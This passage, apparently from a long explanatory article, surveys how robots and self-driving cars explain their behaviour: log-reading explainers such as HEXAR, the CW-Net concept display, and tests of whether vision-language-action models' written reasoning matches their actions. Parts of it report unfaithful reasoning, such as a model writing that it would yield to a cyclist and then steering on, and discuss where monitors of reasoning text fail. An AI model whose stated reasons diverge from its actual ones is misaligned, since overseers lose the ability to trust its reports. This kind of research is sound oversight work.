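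Giving a single reason worked badly in the second video, when the facts changed and MIRIAM's first choice of reason turned out to be wrong. People who had seen the whole list already knew about the right reason, but to the others the system seemed to change its answer. By the third video, though, the group given single detailed reasons gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles work. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that this style might suit less urgent situations.

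All these ratings are people's opinions of their own understanding, and nobody had to predict the vehicle's next move. Each group also had only seven experts. MIRIAM's explanations may not be faithful to the vehicle's actual reasons, because they combine real mission data with an expert's account of the vehicle and don't draw their reasons from its control software. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the same method would work for a neural network whose decisions nobody can read. But if the expert has misunderstood the vehicle, MIRIAM will repeat the misunderstanding, perhaps with high confidence.

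### Language models that read the logs

Templates and decision trees answer only the questions engineers prepared for, whereas a language model can take a question in any wording and compose a reply from the robot's logs. Love and colleagues describe REFLECT, a 2023 system that condenses the robot's plan, camera images and sound recordings into a summary of events. It checks whether each part of the task succeeded, then uses one prompt to look for a failure in execution and another to look for a flaw in the plan. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) presents RONAR, which narrates a robot's experience from several kinds of sensor data, and reports that RONAR made recovery from failures more efficient.

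These systems give one language model a large mixture of information. Love and colleagues suspected that several smaller explainers would do better, each reading the records of one part of the robot. They built HEXAR on a TIAGo, a wheeled service robot, with five explainers:

- For the task planner, a language model reads the instruction, the plan and the status of each step.
- For navigation, a language model reads the navigation logs after a filter has removed repetitive lines.
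- For asking people for help, the causal model produces counterfactual explanations.
- For speech, a template reports when an utterance took too long and the robot cut it off.
- For recommending pizzas, a standard technique called LIME ranks the ingredients by their influence on the choice.

A selector chooses which explainer should answer. It first checks the last plan. If a skill failed, it sends the question to that skill's explainer, and if the plan was invalid, it sends the question to the planner's explainer. Otherwise, a language model chooses an explainer based on the wording of the question.

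To test the system, the researchers deliberately caused 20 situations, so they knew the true reason for each. They put obstacles in the robot's way, left it plugged into its charger and inserted faulty plans. They ran each situation with three different instructions and asked three questions about each run, from "What happened?" to more specific ones, which gave 180 answers. For comparison, they gave the same information to a single language model. In a third version, they ran all five explainers and had a language model combine the results. Every version used the same fairly small language model. Three of the paper's authors marked the answers without knowing which system had produced them.

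| | HEXAR | Single language model | All five explainers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer included the true cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Answer included a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| True cause and nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.7 s | 7.9 s | 10.1 s |

The combined version usually found the cause but mixed it with errors. When the robot stayed put because it was charging, HEXAR gave that reason. The combined version gave it too, but falsely added that the robot had made a bad plan. An owner who believed this would look for a second fault. Irrelevant records seem to make language models report problems that don't exist, so giving a model all the records is a poor way to get a faithful answer.

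HEXAR chose the right explainer 179 times out of 180. In the one exception, the robot's plan for delivering a book left out the trip to the living room. The question of why it had not gone there should have gone to the planner's explainer, but the selector chose the navigation explainer, and the robot gave the unhelpful but not misleading reply that it did not have enough information.

The results come from one robot with five modules, and the advantage over a single language model was uneven. The single model was competitive on planning and navigation and did badly mainly on asking for help, the skill with the causal model, which accounted for eight of the 20 situations. Most situations also had only one cause. In the household example, the planner works correctly from a false report by the camera software, so a selector that looks for a failed skill might find none. Love and colleagues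 acknowledge that their explainers depended little on one another, and suggest letting them query each other in future versions. They also have not tested whether the answers help users.

### When the record is missing

Besch and colleagues compared their wheelchair system with a version that had no access to the robot's records. Both used the same model, which can process images and text. For the version without records, they gave the model a camera image, general information about the robot and the user's question, and instructed it to explain the failure in the first person, as if it were the robot. This version was considerably less accurate in all three tests.

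The drawer example shows why. The robot refuses to open the drawer because its records wrongly list it as already open. An image may show that the drawer is closed, but it can't show what is in those records. A language model chooses words that fit the text and images it has received. If these include the false entry, a reply that mentions it fits well. Without the entry, the model relies on a general idea of what goes wrong with robots, so "the handle is out of my reach" may fit just as well. That reply is a confabulation, but it sounds the same as one based on a record. A more capable model would make better guesses and might admit more often that it doesn't know, but it could not recover information that was never saved.

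With the records, the wheelchair system correctly explained every failure to locate an object. It was right about unmet conditions 79% of the time in a small test of 11 cases, each run three times. Many of its errors came from obscure names. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the model sometimes interpreted as an IKEA bag. When the researchers added a short dictionary of such terms, accuracy rose to 92%. In another early trial, the model concluded that a "greenish mug" was present because the records contained a green apple. Records therefore need names that the model, and preferably the owner, can interpret.

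What engineers need to save depends on the questions they want the robot to answer.

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| "Where did you go?" | Positions and times, with a map that names the places |
| "Why this route rather than that one?" | The goal, the plan, and the facts and costs the planner used at the time |
| "Why didn't you pick up the mug?" | Detected objects, blocked actions and the conditions they lacked |
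| "Why did you stop?" | The status of every module, and any command or safety device that overrode the planner |
| "Who told you to do that?" | Instructions received, with their time and source |

The time of each record matters as much as its content. If the sunlight has moved and the robot has deleted the spill from its records, rerunning the planner with the current facts will produce the kitchen route and won't explain the detour. To reconstruct the decision, the planner has to use the facts as they stood that morning.

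Because engineers cannot foresee every question, Love and colleagues argue for continuously logging key events in sensing, movement and decision-making, beyond what each explainer needs. They cite a 2017 proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box" in robots. Such a general record would also let an investigator check a robot's answer against the logged events, which matters when the software that composes the answer can itself make mistakes.

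## Can a self-driving car's neural network show why it stopped?

A robot that answers from its logs can only report reasons its software has stored. When a neural network makes a self-driving car brake, the logs may contain the sensor readings, the selected path and thousands of intermediate numbers, but no entry that an engineer could read as "cyclist ahead". Researchers at MIT and Motional, a driverless taxi developer, therefore changed the network so that it has to compute a short list of named concepts before it can select a path.

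In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues call this method the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, and report testing it on a real car. *Nature* published a revised version in September 2026 with more data and studies, so its figures may differ from those in the 2024 preprint.

### How CW-Net works

The car's planner receives a summary of the surroundings and gives a score to each of a set of candidate paths. The car then follows the path with the best score. In simplified notation, let x stand for the scene and the candidate paths, f for every layer of the neural network except the last, and w for the last layer:

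scores = w(f(x))

The output of f is a long list of numbers with no labels. CW-Net removes w and puts two new parts in its place:

scores = h(g(f(x)))

The first new part, g, is a concept classifier. For each concept on a fixed list, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", it uses the numbers from f to estimate the probability that the concept applies. The second part, h, scores the paths using only these probabilities. A display in the car shows the probabilities as the car drives.

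The researchers froze f, leaving its learned weights unchanged, and trained only g and h. The classifier had to reproduce the concept labels in a dataset of 130 million driving scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. Together, the two new parts also had to imitate the original planner's driving decisions. Freezing f matters because engineers often want to find its mistakes. If the original network had learned to treat some harmless pattern as a stopped vehicle, retraining all of it might remove that error or add a different one, and the display would no longer help explain the old planner.

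Tomov (2026), an engineer at Motional and a co-author of the study, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, and the car can report which one. He calls these explanations "causally faithful", in contrast to explanations in sentences that may be easy to understand but inaccurate. The design guarantees that the scene can affect the scores only through the concepts, because h has no other input, but it does not guarantee that the most prominent concept on the display is the one that caused the car to brake.

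Replacing w also slightly changes the planner that drives the car. The preprint reports average driving scores within 1% of the original's, but similar averages can hide differences in individual scenes, as the paired runs in *RoboCasa-Shift* showed. CW-Net's concepts explain the wrapped planner, and they explain the original only as far as the two planners agree in a given scene.

### Three stops on a test track

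The researchers installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and drove it on a private track, with a safety driver who could take over. They used an earlier, experimental version of Motional's planner, which Tomov describes as competitive but with notable gaps. Using this version gave them some surprising behaviour to explain.

In one test, the car stopped near parked cars. The concepts on the display came from a variant of CW-Net that ran in parallel with the planner and did not affect its decision, so the car would have stopped in the same way with the variant switched off. The argument that the concepts must have caused the behaviour, because everything passes through them, therefore does not apply to this test. The variant can still be informative, since it uses the planner's own internal numbers.

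In another test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The display instead showed a stopped vehicle as the reason, although there was none ahead. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. Tomov attributes the phantom vehicle to the planner's past training data and reports that the explanation helped the team understand and eventually resolve the problem.

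The car still stopped after the cone was removed, but this did not prove that the phantom vehicle caused the stop. CW-Net allows a more direct test. An engineer can set the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero, leave the other concepts unchanged, and see whether h now ranks a path that continues above one that stops. With an ordinary neural network, the engineer would first have to find which unlabelled numbers represented the vehicle.

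In the most worrying test, the car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver reasonably assumed the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the display showed a low value for "close to cyclist", and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the experimental planner to use that information. The planner chose a path that would have caused a collision, and a backup system braked when the car got too close.

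The low value therefore described the planner accurately but did not explain the stop. The backup braking system stopped the car, and CW-Net does not cover that system. To explain such a stop, a car would need something like HEXAR's selector that checks for overrides before sending any question to the planner.

A display that covered only the backup system would also have been misleading. It would have correctly shown that the car braked because a cyclist was close, and the driver might have concluded that nothing was wrong. To recognize the danger, the driver would have needed to know both that the car had stopped successfully and that the planner had not responded to the cyclist.

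### How often are the concepts right?

In the preprint, CW-Net's judgements about which concepts were present matched the labels 54% of the time (accuracy). It detected 77% of the concepts labelled as present (recall), but only 23% of the concepts it reported were labelled as present (precision). If a single concept had this recall and precision and was present 100 times, CW-Net would report it about 335 times and be right 77 times.

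This makes the display a poor guide to what is on the road, though it could still be a good guide to the planner's reasoning. The phantom vehicle beside the cone would count as an error in these figures, yet it was the most useful thing on the display. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* makes the same distinction, noting that a concept can accurately reveal a mistake inside the planner without showing what is happening outside the car.

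So many false reports are hard for a safety driver to use. Treating each one as a sign of danger would keep the driver alarmed most of the time, but learning to ignore them might mean ignoring the phantom vehicle too. Low values are also ambiguous. If the cyclist concept had average recall, CW-Net would miss about one real cyclist in four, even if the planner used the information properly. One low reading would be a reason to slow down, but diagnosing the fault would require several approaches and a look at the planner's inputs.

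### Did the concepts help people predict the car?

In the preprint's online study of 120 people, participants' average agreement with a wrong mental model of the car was much lower with CW-Net's explanations (3.37) than without them (5.46). The safety driver had made this kind of mistake about the cone.

It is weaker evidence that people can tell good explanations from bad ones. When the obvious guess is wrong, almost any credible explanation that suggests a different answer will make people less confident in that guess. A test of calibrated reliance would also need false explanations and situations where the obvious guess is right.

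In the published version's studies, participants predicted what the car would do. According to The Rundown, one study involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another analysed data from 99 participants who had passed attention checks. It compared CW-Net's concepts with information about speed and steering, which is a tougher comparison than showing people nothing because speed and steering are already good clues to what a car will do next. The concepts improved predictions, including those of surprising events.

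The 99-person study used recordings from a car that a person drove on public roads in Las Vegas. The planner did not control the car, and participants at home did not have to take over from it. According to The Rundown, the researchers also acknowledge on their project page that they tested few scenarios and one type of planner, and that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. A safety driver approaching a cyclist has little time for that, and looking at a display takes attention away from the road.

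### When the concept on display is not the one that mattered

All of a planner's decisions can pass through its concepts while the display still gives the wrong impression. Suppose that h calculates the score for a braking path as

score = v + 40c

where v is the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" and c is the value for "close to cyclist". The car brakes if the score is above 2.

| | v | c | Score | Result |
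|---|---|---|---|---|
| First moment | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.70 | The car continues |
| Second moment | 0.90 | 0.06 | 3.30 | The car brakes |

Only the cyclist value changed between the two moments, rising from 2% to 6%. Because the display shows a stopped vehicle at 90% and almost no sign of a cyclist both times, someone watching would probably think the stopped vehicle caused the braking.

A value labelled "cyclist" can end up carrying information about a bend in the road, because the training does not rule this out. When there is no cyclist, the classifier only needs to keep the value low, so the difference between 2% and 6% hardly matters. But the scoring layer is trained to imitate the original planner, and it can use any small variation in the value that helps it do so.

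In the preprint *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested how often this kind of thing happens. Julie Shah of MIT, a senior author of the CW-Net study, is also an author of this audit. The researchers applied CW-Net's architecture to a simulated aircraft and a driving game, but did not test the road vehicle's planner.

The simulated aircraft follows another aircraft through its manoeuvres, and its policy outputs pitch and roll commands. The aircraft is always in either lead or lag pursuit and either climbing or diving, so exactly two of the four concepts are present at any time.

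For example, the audit software can compare two similar moments in lead pursuit, one in a climb and the other in a dive. Lag pursuit is absent from both, so its value should not affect the commands. The software starts with the concept values from the climb and replaces them with those from the dive, one group at a time. It changes "climb" and "dive" together because the aircraft cannot do both at once. After each replacement, it reruns the final layer and records how much the commands change. It repeats this for many matched moments and every order of replacement, then averages the results.

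If replacing the "lag pursuit" value changes the commands, an absent concept is carrying information about the climb or dive. Writing Eⱼ for the size of the average change due to concept j, the audit calculates

share carried by present concepts = (sum of Eⱼ over present concepts) ÷ (sum of Eⱼ over all concepts)

The ideal share is close to 100%. If all four aircraft concepts had equal effects, the share would be 50%. In the driving game, exactly one of "left", "right" and "straight" is present at a time, so equal effects would give 33.3%.

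| | Aircraft: share carried by present concepts | Driving game: share carried by present concept | Aircraft: action error | Driving game: action error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-Net | 50.0% | 33.1% | 0.122 | 0.0015 |
| CCW-Net without causal training | 88.1% | 87.5% | 0.124 | 0.0419 |
| CCW-Net | 94.5% | 89.8% | 0.125 | 0.0419 |

Rountree and colleagues propose a new method called CCW-Net. The action error is the mean squared difference from the expert's actions, so lower is better.

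CW-Net did no better than an equal spread in either test, although it classified the concepts well. It was right 91.2% of the time about lead and lag pursuit, 98.2% about climbing and diving, and 90.0% in the driving game. An engineer who checked only the labels' accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

For each aircraft concept, the audit counts only comparisons in which that concept's own label stays the same. In the example above, it counts the effects of "lead pursuit" and "lag pursuit", but not the effect of changing from "climb" to "dive". The 50.0% aircraft figure therefore means that absent concepts were responsible for half of the side effects when something else changed, not for half of every command.

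The driving game gives a more direct result because its one present concept changes in every comparison, so the audit always includes the effect of that change. Even so, the concepts that had actually changed accounted for only about a third of the total. A driver who saw "left" on a display would have learned which way the car was turning, but not which value produced the steering command.

These results contradict the second part of Motional's claim if it is read as a claim about the design in general. They do not show how large the problem is on the road, where the cars use a different planner with other concepts. Engineers would have to audit that planner to find out.

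### Making the displayed concepts matter

CCW-Net also keeps the original network frozen and makes every influence pass through concepts, but it can represent each concept as a vector, a short list of numbers. The vector's length indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can indicate how, such as whether a left turn is gentle or sharp. If the length is zero, the concept adds nothing to the sum from which the final layer calculates its output, so absent concepts have less room to carry information about something else.

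The researchers then add causal training, which penalises the network when its concepts fail certain tests. Let h(0) be the output when every concept is zero, and let Δⱼ be the change when only concept j takes its actual value. The main requirements are:

- **Necessity:** replacing an absent concept with an artificial "present" version should leave the output unchanged.
- **Sufficiency:** h(0) plus the Δⱼ of the present concepts should equal the expert's action.
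- **Independence:** the Δⱼ of all the concepts should add up to the whole change in output from h(0).

An extra penalty stops one present concept from doing all the work while another does none.

The necessity requirement trains the final layer to ignore an absent concept even when someone switches it on. This makes the explanation cleaner, but it could make it harder for an operator to correct a car by telling it that a cyclist is there.

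Most of the improvement came from the new architecture, which scored 88.1% for the aircraft and 87.5% in the driving game without causal training. Causal training added 6.4 and 2.3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence intervals with and without it overlap in both tests. The evidence therefore supports changing the architecture much more strongly than adding causal training.

The average for the driving game also hides a weakness in left turns. The present concept accounted for 98.1% of the effect when the car was going straight, but only 74.5% in left turns. The rest of the effect in left turns came from concepts that were supposed to be absent, mostly "straight". This matters because a driver is more likely to want an explanation during a turn.

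CCW-Net also imitated the expert much less closely in the driving game. Its error was about 28 times that of CW-Net, although both could complete the track. This may be because the concept "left" doesn't specify how sharply to turn. Small variations in CW-Net's three values can carry that detail unnoticed, but CCW-Net has less room for it because it used only one number per concept in this test. In the aircraft test, which used 16 numbers per concept, the errors were almost equal. If so, a network whose list of concepts is too coarse can't both drive precisely and give explanations that match how it makes decisions.

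An older design, the concept bottleneck model, has the same problem as CW-Net. The researchers tested it on photographs of birds, using 112 attributes such as "has yellow belly". It recognised attributes with 97.7% accuracy, but the attributes that were present accounted for only 41.6% of the effect on its choice of species. CCW-Net's architecture scored 91.3% without any causal training.

Mistakes in the training labels can undo much of the benefit. When Rountree and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels in separate runs, the share carried by present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6% for the aircraft and from 75.3% to 61.8% in the driving game, while concept accuracy changed by about a percentage point or less. Leaving 90% of the data unlabelled did much less harm. For a company labelling millions of road scenes, a small set of careful labels may be more useful than a large set of unreliable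 ones.

The method would need some changes to audit a road planner, because its main test depends on concepts that exclude each other, such as climbing and diving. A car can approach a stopped vehicle and a cyclist at the same time. The bird attributes can also occur together, so the researchers set each one to "absent" in turn and measured how much the output changed. Motional's engineers could do the same with recorded road scenes, and check whether removing the concept that a safety driver would have blamed for a stop is what makes the planner drive on.

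## Can a robot's own account of its reasoning be trusted?

CW-Net's display gives a driver a few probabilities to interpret. Other robots write sentences about what they see and what they are about to do, such as "the mug is to the left of the gripper, so move left". These sentences are much easier to read, and they look like reasons. Whether they are the real reasons depends partly on how the text connects to the part of the software that chooses the movement.

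### Narrators, reasoning policies and silent policies

A narrator is a separate program that describes what the robot has done. RONAR and the underwater chat interface MIRIAM work this way. The robot chooses its movement before the narrator produces a sentence, so the sentence cannot have caused the movement. The narrator can still give the true cause if it has a record of the decision.

A reasoning policy writes first and moves afterwards. It is a vision-language-action model with an extra step. With z for the text, o for the observation and l for the instruction, the two steps are

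z_t ~ π_θ(· | o_t, l)

a_t ~ π_θ(· | z_t, o_t, l)

The text can influence the movement because it is an input to the second step. But the camera images and the instruction are also inputs, so the network may learn to rely on them and largely ignore the text.

Some developers use reasoning text only in training. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, left the reasoning text out of some training examples so that the network learned to act with or without it. On a set of simulated household tasks, the resulting policy succeeded about 90% of the time without writing anything, roughly as often as a policy that wrote out its reasoning. On a real robot arm, the policy that wrote out its reasoning still did best, but the policies that did not ran about three times as fast. Giving the network meaningless filler did not help, which suggests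 that the benefit comes from what the network learns from the text and not from the extra computation.

A policy that runs with its text output switched off produces no explanation of a particular movement. An engineer could switch the text back on and get a reason afterwards, but the robot would have moved without generating that reason.

### Embodied chain-of-thought, step by step

Language models often solve problems better when they write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapted it to robot arms. Their policy writes six things before each movement. If the instruction is to put a carrot in a red bowl and the arm is already holding the carrot, the text runs as follows:

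1. The task in its own words: put the carrot in the red bowl.
2. A plan: move to the carrot, grasp it, move to the bowl, release it.
3. The current step, with a reason: the robot has grasped the carrot, so move to the bowl.
4. A direction, with a reason: the bowl is to the right, so move right.
5. The position of the gripper in the camera image.
6. The name and position of every object in the image.

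The network outputs the movement last. The whole sequence takes about 350 tokens (the word fragments and numbers that a language model produces one at a time), compared with seven for the movement alone.

To teach a network to write such text, the researchers needed millions of examples. They started from recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control, but nobody had recorded what those people were thinking. Software therefore worked out the direction of each movement, and Google's Gemini language model wrote a plan and brief reasons to fit those directions. The policy's text may still steer the arm, but its "because" clauses imitate explanations that Gemini wrote after the fact, which may not match the reasons people had for moving the arm as they did.

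The method improved performance. With a familiar camera view, the policy succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with 44% for a policy trained on the same robot recordings without reasoning. A version that wrote only about the steps of the task, with no positions or directions, reached 48%.

The text also helped to diagnose failures. In one trial the instruction was to pick up a screwdriver, but the arm reached for a hammer. The text showed that the network had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues warn that this inspection is not "bullet-proof", because the network could write one plan and carry out another. However, they found that text and movement often agreed.

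Their best evidence that the policy's written reasoning affects the robot's movement comes from editing that reasoning. On the hardest tasks, where the policy succeeded 32% of the time, a person could interrupt once and say something like "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to fit, and the policy continued from the new text. Success rose by 48 percentage points. Policies without written reasoning gained less from the same kind of help.

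### What the developers of newer systems report

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) uses the term "embodied reasoning" for a model's ability to connect objects and spatial ideas to the real world. Its successor, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), can write a "thinking trace" before it moves. When asked to sort clothes, for example, it writes a short step, such as moving the gripper closer to the clothes, and then turns that step into motion. The developers report that it does considerably better on multi-step tasks with thinking switched on. They also report, as a qualitative observation, that people can inspect the trace and predict the robot's next steps.

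*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether reasoning is functional, meaning that it improves performance, from whether it is faithful. Comparing a robot with reasoning turned on and off tests only whether the reasoning is functional. Reasoning could help the robot on average even if the text accompanying a particular movement has little to do with that movement.

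NVIDIA's Alpamayo models do the same for driving. They write what the company calls a "Chain of Causation", typically one sentence that links a decision to its cause, such as slowing down because of speed bumps ahead. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), people and software together labelled the training examples. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good outputs, to improve the reasoning, the path and how well the two agree.

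Even with a reward for agreement, the camera images can affect the steering without going through the sentence. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes one network that processes the images, the car's recent motion and the prompt, and then writes the sentence. A second network produces the path and has access to the first network's internal results for all of these, including the images. The car could therefore brake for a pedestrian detected in the images even if the sentence doesn't mention one.

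Foutter and colleagues checked whether better driving came with better reasoning in Alpamayo. An annotator compared its outputs on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often predicted the path more accurately even when its reasoning had not improved or did not match the scene.

### Testing whether the words matter

Suppose a household robot is carrying a mug to the sink and writes, "There is a spill in the kitchen, so go through the hallway." An engineer can keep the camera images and random seed fixed, change only the text, and measure how far the planned path moves. The figures below are invented examples for two robots that wrote this same sentence.

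| Change | Robot A: path moves by | Robot B: path moves by |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | 4 cm | 4 cm |
| "The kitchen is dry, so go straight across" | 7 cm | 150 cm |
| Text deleted | 6 cm | 90 cm |
| Original text, but camera images blanked | 200 cm | 200 cm |

A network may react slightly to any change of wording, so the engineer subtracts the effect of the paraphrase from the effect of the contradiction. Changing the meaning of the sentence moved Robot A's path by 7 − 4 = 3 cm, or 1.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras. For Robot B the result is 146 cm, or 73%. The engineer must also check that Robot B's new path crosses the kitchen, because a large change in the wrong direction would mean the text disturbs the robot without steering it. Deleting the text is a cruder test, since a network that has always had text may behave oddly without it.

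Next, the engineer changes the room instead of the text. If the "spill" is a strip of sunlight, closing the curtain removes it. Robot B should now write that the floor is clear and drive straight across. If it still writes about a spill, that sentence does not depend on the strip of sunlight.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on four driving models, including two versions of Alpamayo. They negated the stated decision, swapped in a decision from another scene or deleted the text, and compared the results with those from paraphrases and blanked cameras, as in the example. For three of the models, they also erased the object named in the reasoning from the camera images, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. Changing the meaning of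 the text moved the paths much less than blanking the cameras did, and the researchers conclude that reasoning and driving are weakly coupled. But blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so an effect that looks small by comparison can still matter at a pedestrian crossing.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) uses questions to study the same problem. It sorts the objects in each scene into active causes of the car's behaviour, dormant causes and distractions, and tests whether a model can tell them apart and plan accordingly.

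An easier method is to compare the stated intention with the path taken. *Do What You Say* uses the term "Embodied Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Gap" for a mismatch between the written plan and the physical result. A mismatch is clear evidence of a problem, but agreement does not prove that the plan guided the action. A car may write "stop for the red light" and stop because two parts of the network each responded to the light, without either influencing the other. Foutter and colleagues state formally that consistent text is necessary for a policy to be faithful, but not sufficient.

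Developers can train a model for consistency. Foutter and colleagues built a critic, a model that checks whether the scene, description, justification, decision and path fit together, and rewarded a driving model for passing the check. Of the driving model's outputs, 61.4% were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, though its average path error was about 4% higher. A supervisor would notice fewer contradictions in its text, but could not tell from the consistency score whether the text had gained any more control over the driving.

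### Driving models that hardly need their reasoning

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a driving model on about 50,000 scenes and withheld different information from each. They use "priors" to mean the car's speed, recent path and route, which the model receives as text. The scores below are out of 100 and come from a simulation in which the car follows its own plans.

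| Information used in training and driving | Score |
|---|---|
| Cameras, priors and written reasoning | 92.4 |
| Cameras and priors | 92.6 |
| Priors only | 92.5 |
| Cameras and written reasoning, no priors | 79.2 |

The model drove just as well without reasoning, and also without cameras. Apparently it had learned to continue what the car was already doing, which is usually correct for the next three seconds. The researchers then replaced the decision in the reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2.

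They also examined individual drives instead of average scores. They kept the images and the car's current state the same but mirrored the sideways part of its recent path. In every output they inspected, the text gave correct reasons based on the scene, but the planned path followed the mirrored history. For example, the text supported a left turn while the path went right.

Song and colleagues trained these models themselves, and other models may rely more on the reasoning they write. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, found signs of this in Alpamayo 1.5. In one scene, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model wrote that it should accelerate because the light for straight-ahead traffic was green. When the researchers substituted a sentence about stopping for the arrow, the model's planned path had the car slowing towards a stop.

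They also built a monitor, a separate model that uses the camera images and the words so far to predict whether the reasoning will be correct. If it predicts an error, it adjusts the next words. In simulation, this raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. On the 300 most challenging of 888 clips, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%.

That improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers defined the challenging clips as those in which the original model had strayed far from the recorded path. Some of those runs were probably unlucky, and a second attempt would tend to go better with or without the monitor. The published percentages imply that collisions fell from 46 to 32 on the challenging clips but rose from 98 to 104 on the other 588, and the overall reduction was not statistically significant. However, a rival method that picked the best of four complete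 reasoning texts had no fewer collisions on the same clips, so luck may not explain the whole improvement.

The braking figures are also hard to interpret. With the monitor, the number of statements about braking on the challenging clips rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total change in speed after them changed from −8.4 to −24.0 metres per second. If these totals are plain sums, the average slowdown per statement was less than half a centimetre per second in both cases. The text seems to have some influence on Alpamayo's driving, but a statement about braking is a poor predictor of whether the car is about to brake.

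The text is also unreliable in unusual situations, when a supervisor would most want to read it. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to insert hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 responded appropriately in its reasoning 16.9% of the time and in its path 15.4%, but the two matched in only 4.6% of cases. In one scene it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing. The model trained with the critic reached 7.6%, or about five scenes instead of three. None of the models had trained on artificial images, and another AI model judged the results, so the exact rates are weak evidence about real roads.

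### One robot arm, two opposite-looking results

DeepThinkVLA is a policy for robot arms that writes its reasoning before every ten movements. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepThinkVLA* that reasoning helps only if training ties it to success at the task. They found that without this link, a policy that had learned to write reasoning lost 32.0 percentage points when conditions changed, about as much as a policy with no reasoning, which lost 31.6. They therefore rewarded DeepThinkVLA for completing tasks.

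Two groups have since tested whether the finished policy follows its own text. Karnik and colleagues replaced the text in 100 simulated episodes but left the instruction unchanged. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, also changed the instruction by replacing each object it named with another, so "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box".

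| Study | Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnik and colleagues | Correct | The policy's own | 86% |
| Karnik and colleagues | Correct | Corrected | 89% |
| Karnik and colleagues | Correct | Gibberish | 90% |
| Karnik and colleagues | Correct | None | 91% |
| Trinh and colleagues | Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Trinh and colleagues | Wrong object | Generated from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
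| Trinh and colleagues | Wrong object | Generated from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the first study, gibberish worked as well as accurate text, within a margin of error of about ten points either way. In the second, the correct text rescued nearly half of all episodes and improved performance on all ten tasks.

The results are compatible if the policy uses its written reasoning mainly for information it can't get elsewhere. Karnik and colleagues left the correct instruction in place, so the policy could get its goal from that instead. Trinh and colleagues corrupted the instruction and used a scene in which all ten tasks were possible, so only the reasoning could supply the original goal. Part of the recovery may also have come from removing misleading text, since they did not test the wrong instruction without any reasoning. Relying on the reasoning also means that errors in it can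 make the arm act incorrectly.

Trinh and colleagues cite a similar result for language models without robots. Scott Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that when a model cannot solve a problem without writing out its steps, those steps must appear in the text, where a monitor can read them. This is reassuring only for hard problems. A robot that can see a mug and has been told to fetch it does not need to write anything down, so what it writes about the mug may not affect what it does. Trinh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Shikhar Shiromani and Leo Richter, who found that programs monitoring such text can do well on average but fail on the inputs where no other safeguard remains.

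Karnik and colleagues also compared DeepThinkVLA's stated intentions with its gripper's movements. When the stated intention was to grasp or release, the gripper moved that way 9.0% of the time, the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and less than 2 mm the rest of the time. Many of the cases with little movement may not be mismatches, because the arm could still have been on its way to the object or already holding it. The opposite movements are harder to explain. After a stated intention to release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

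### What no account can supply

Even a perfectly faithful account cannot include an object that the robot's sensors missed. If the camera does not pick up a glass door, the robot will describe a clear path and drive ahead. A consistency check would pass this because the description, decision and movement all agree. Karnik and colleagues' monitor receives the same images as the policy, so it would probably miss the door too. Somebody has to look at the scene, or the robot needs another kind of sensor.

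The text also cannot describe causes in parts of the robot that the network writing it cannot access. Alpamayo finishes its written explanation before the second network produces the path. A safety backup may act even later, as when the backup brake stopped Motional's test car for a cyclist.

A robot's forecasts of its own behaviour can also be unreliable. Zawalski and colleagues trained one version of their policy to predict the next four positions of its gripper, which gives operators a rough preview that the researchers call imperfect. Predicting behaviour in a situation the robot has never encountered is much harder. If an owner asks what the robot will do when a child runs into the kitchen, a language model can produce a sensible answer from its training text about robots and children. But the policy that moves the robot may never have been trained on recordings of a child, and asking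 the question does not make it generate a movement. An engineer would learn more by editing a child into the camera images and running the policy on them, although image editing can introduce its own errors.

### Why an imperfect account can still be useful

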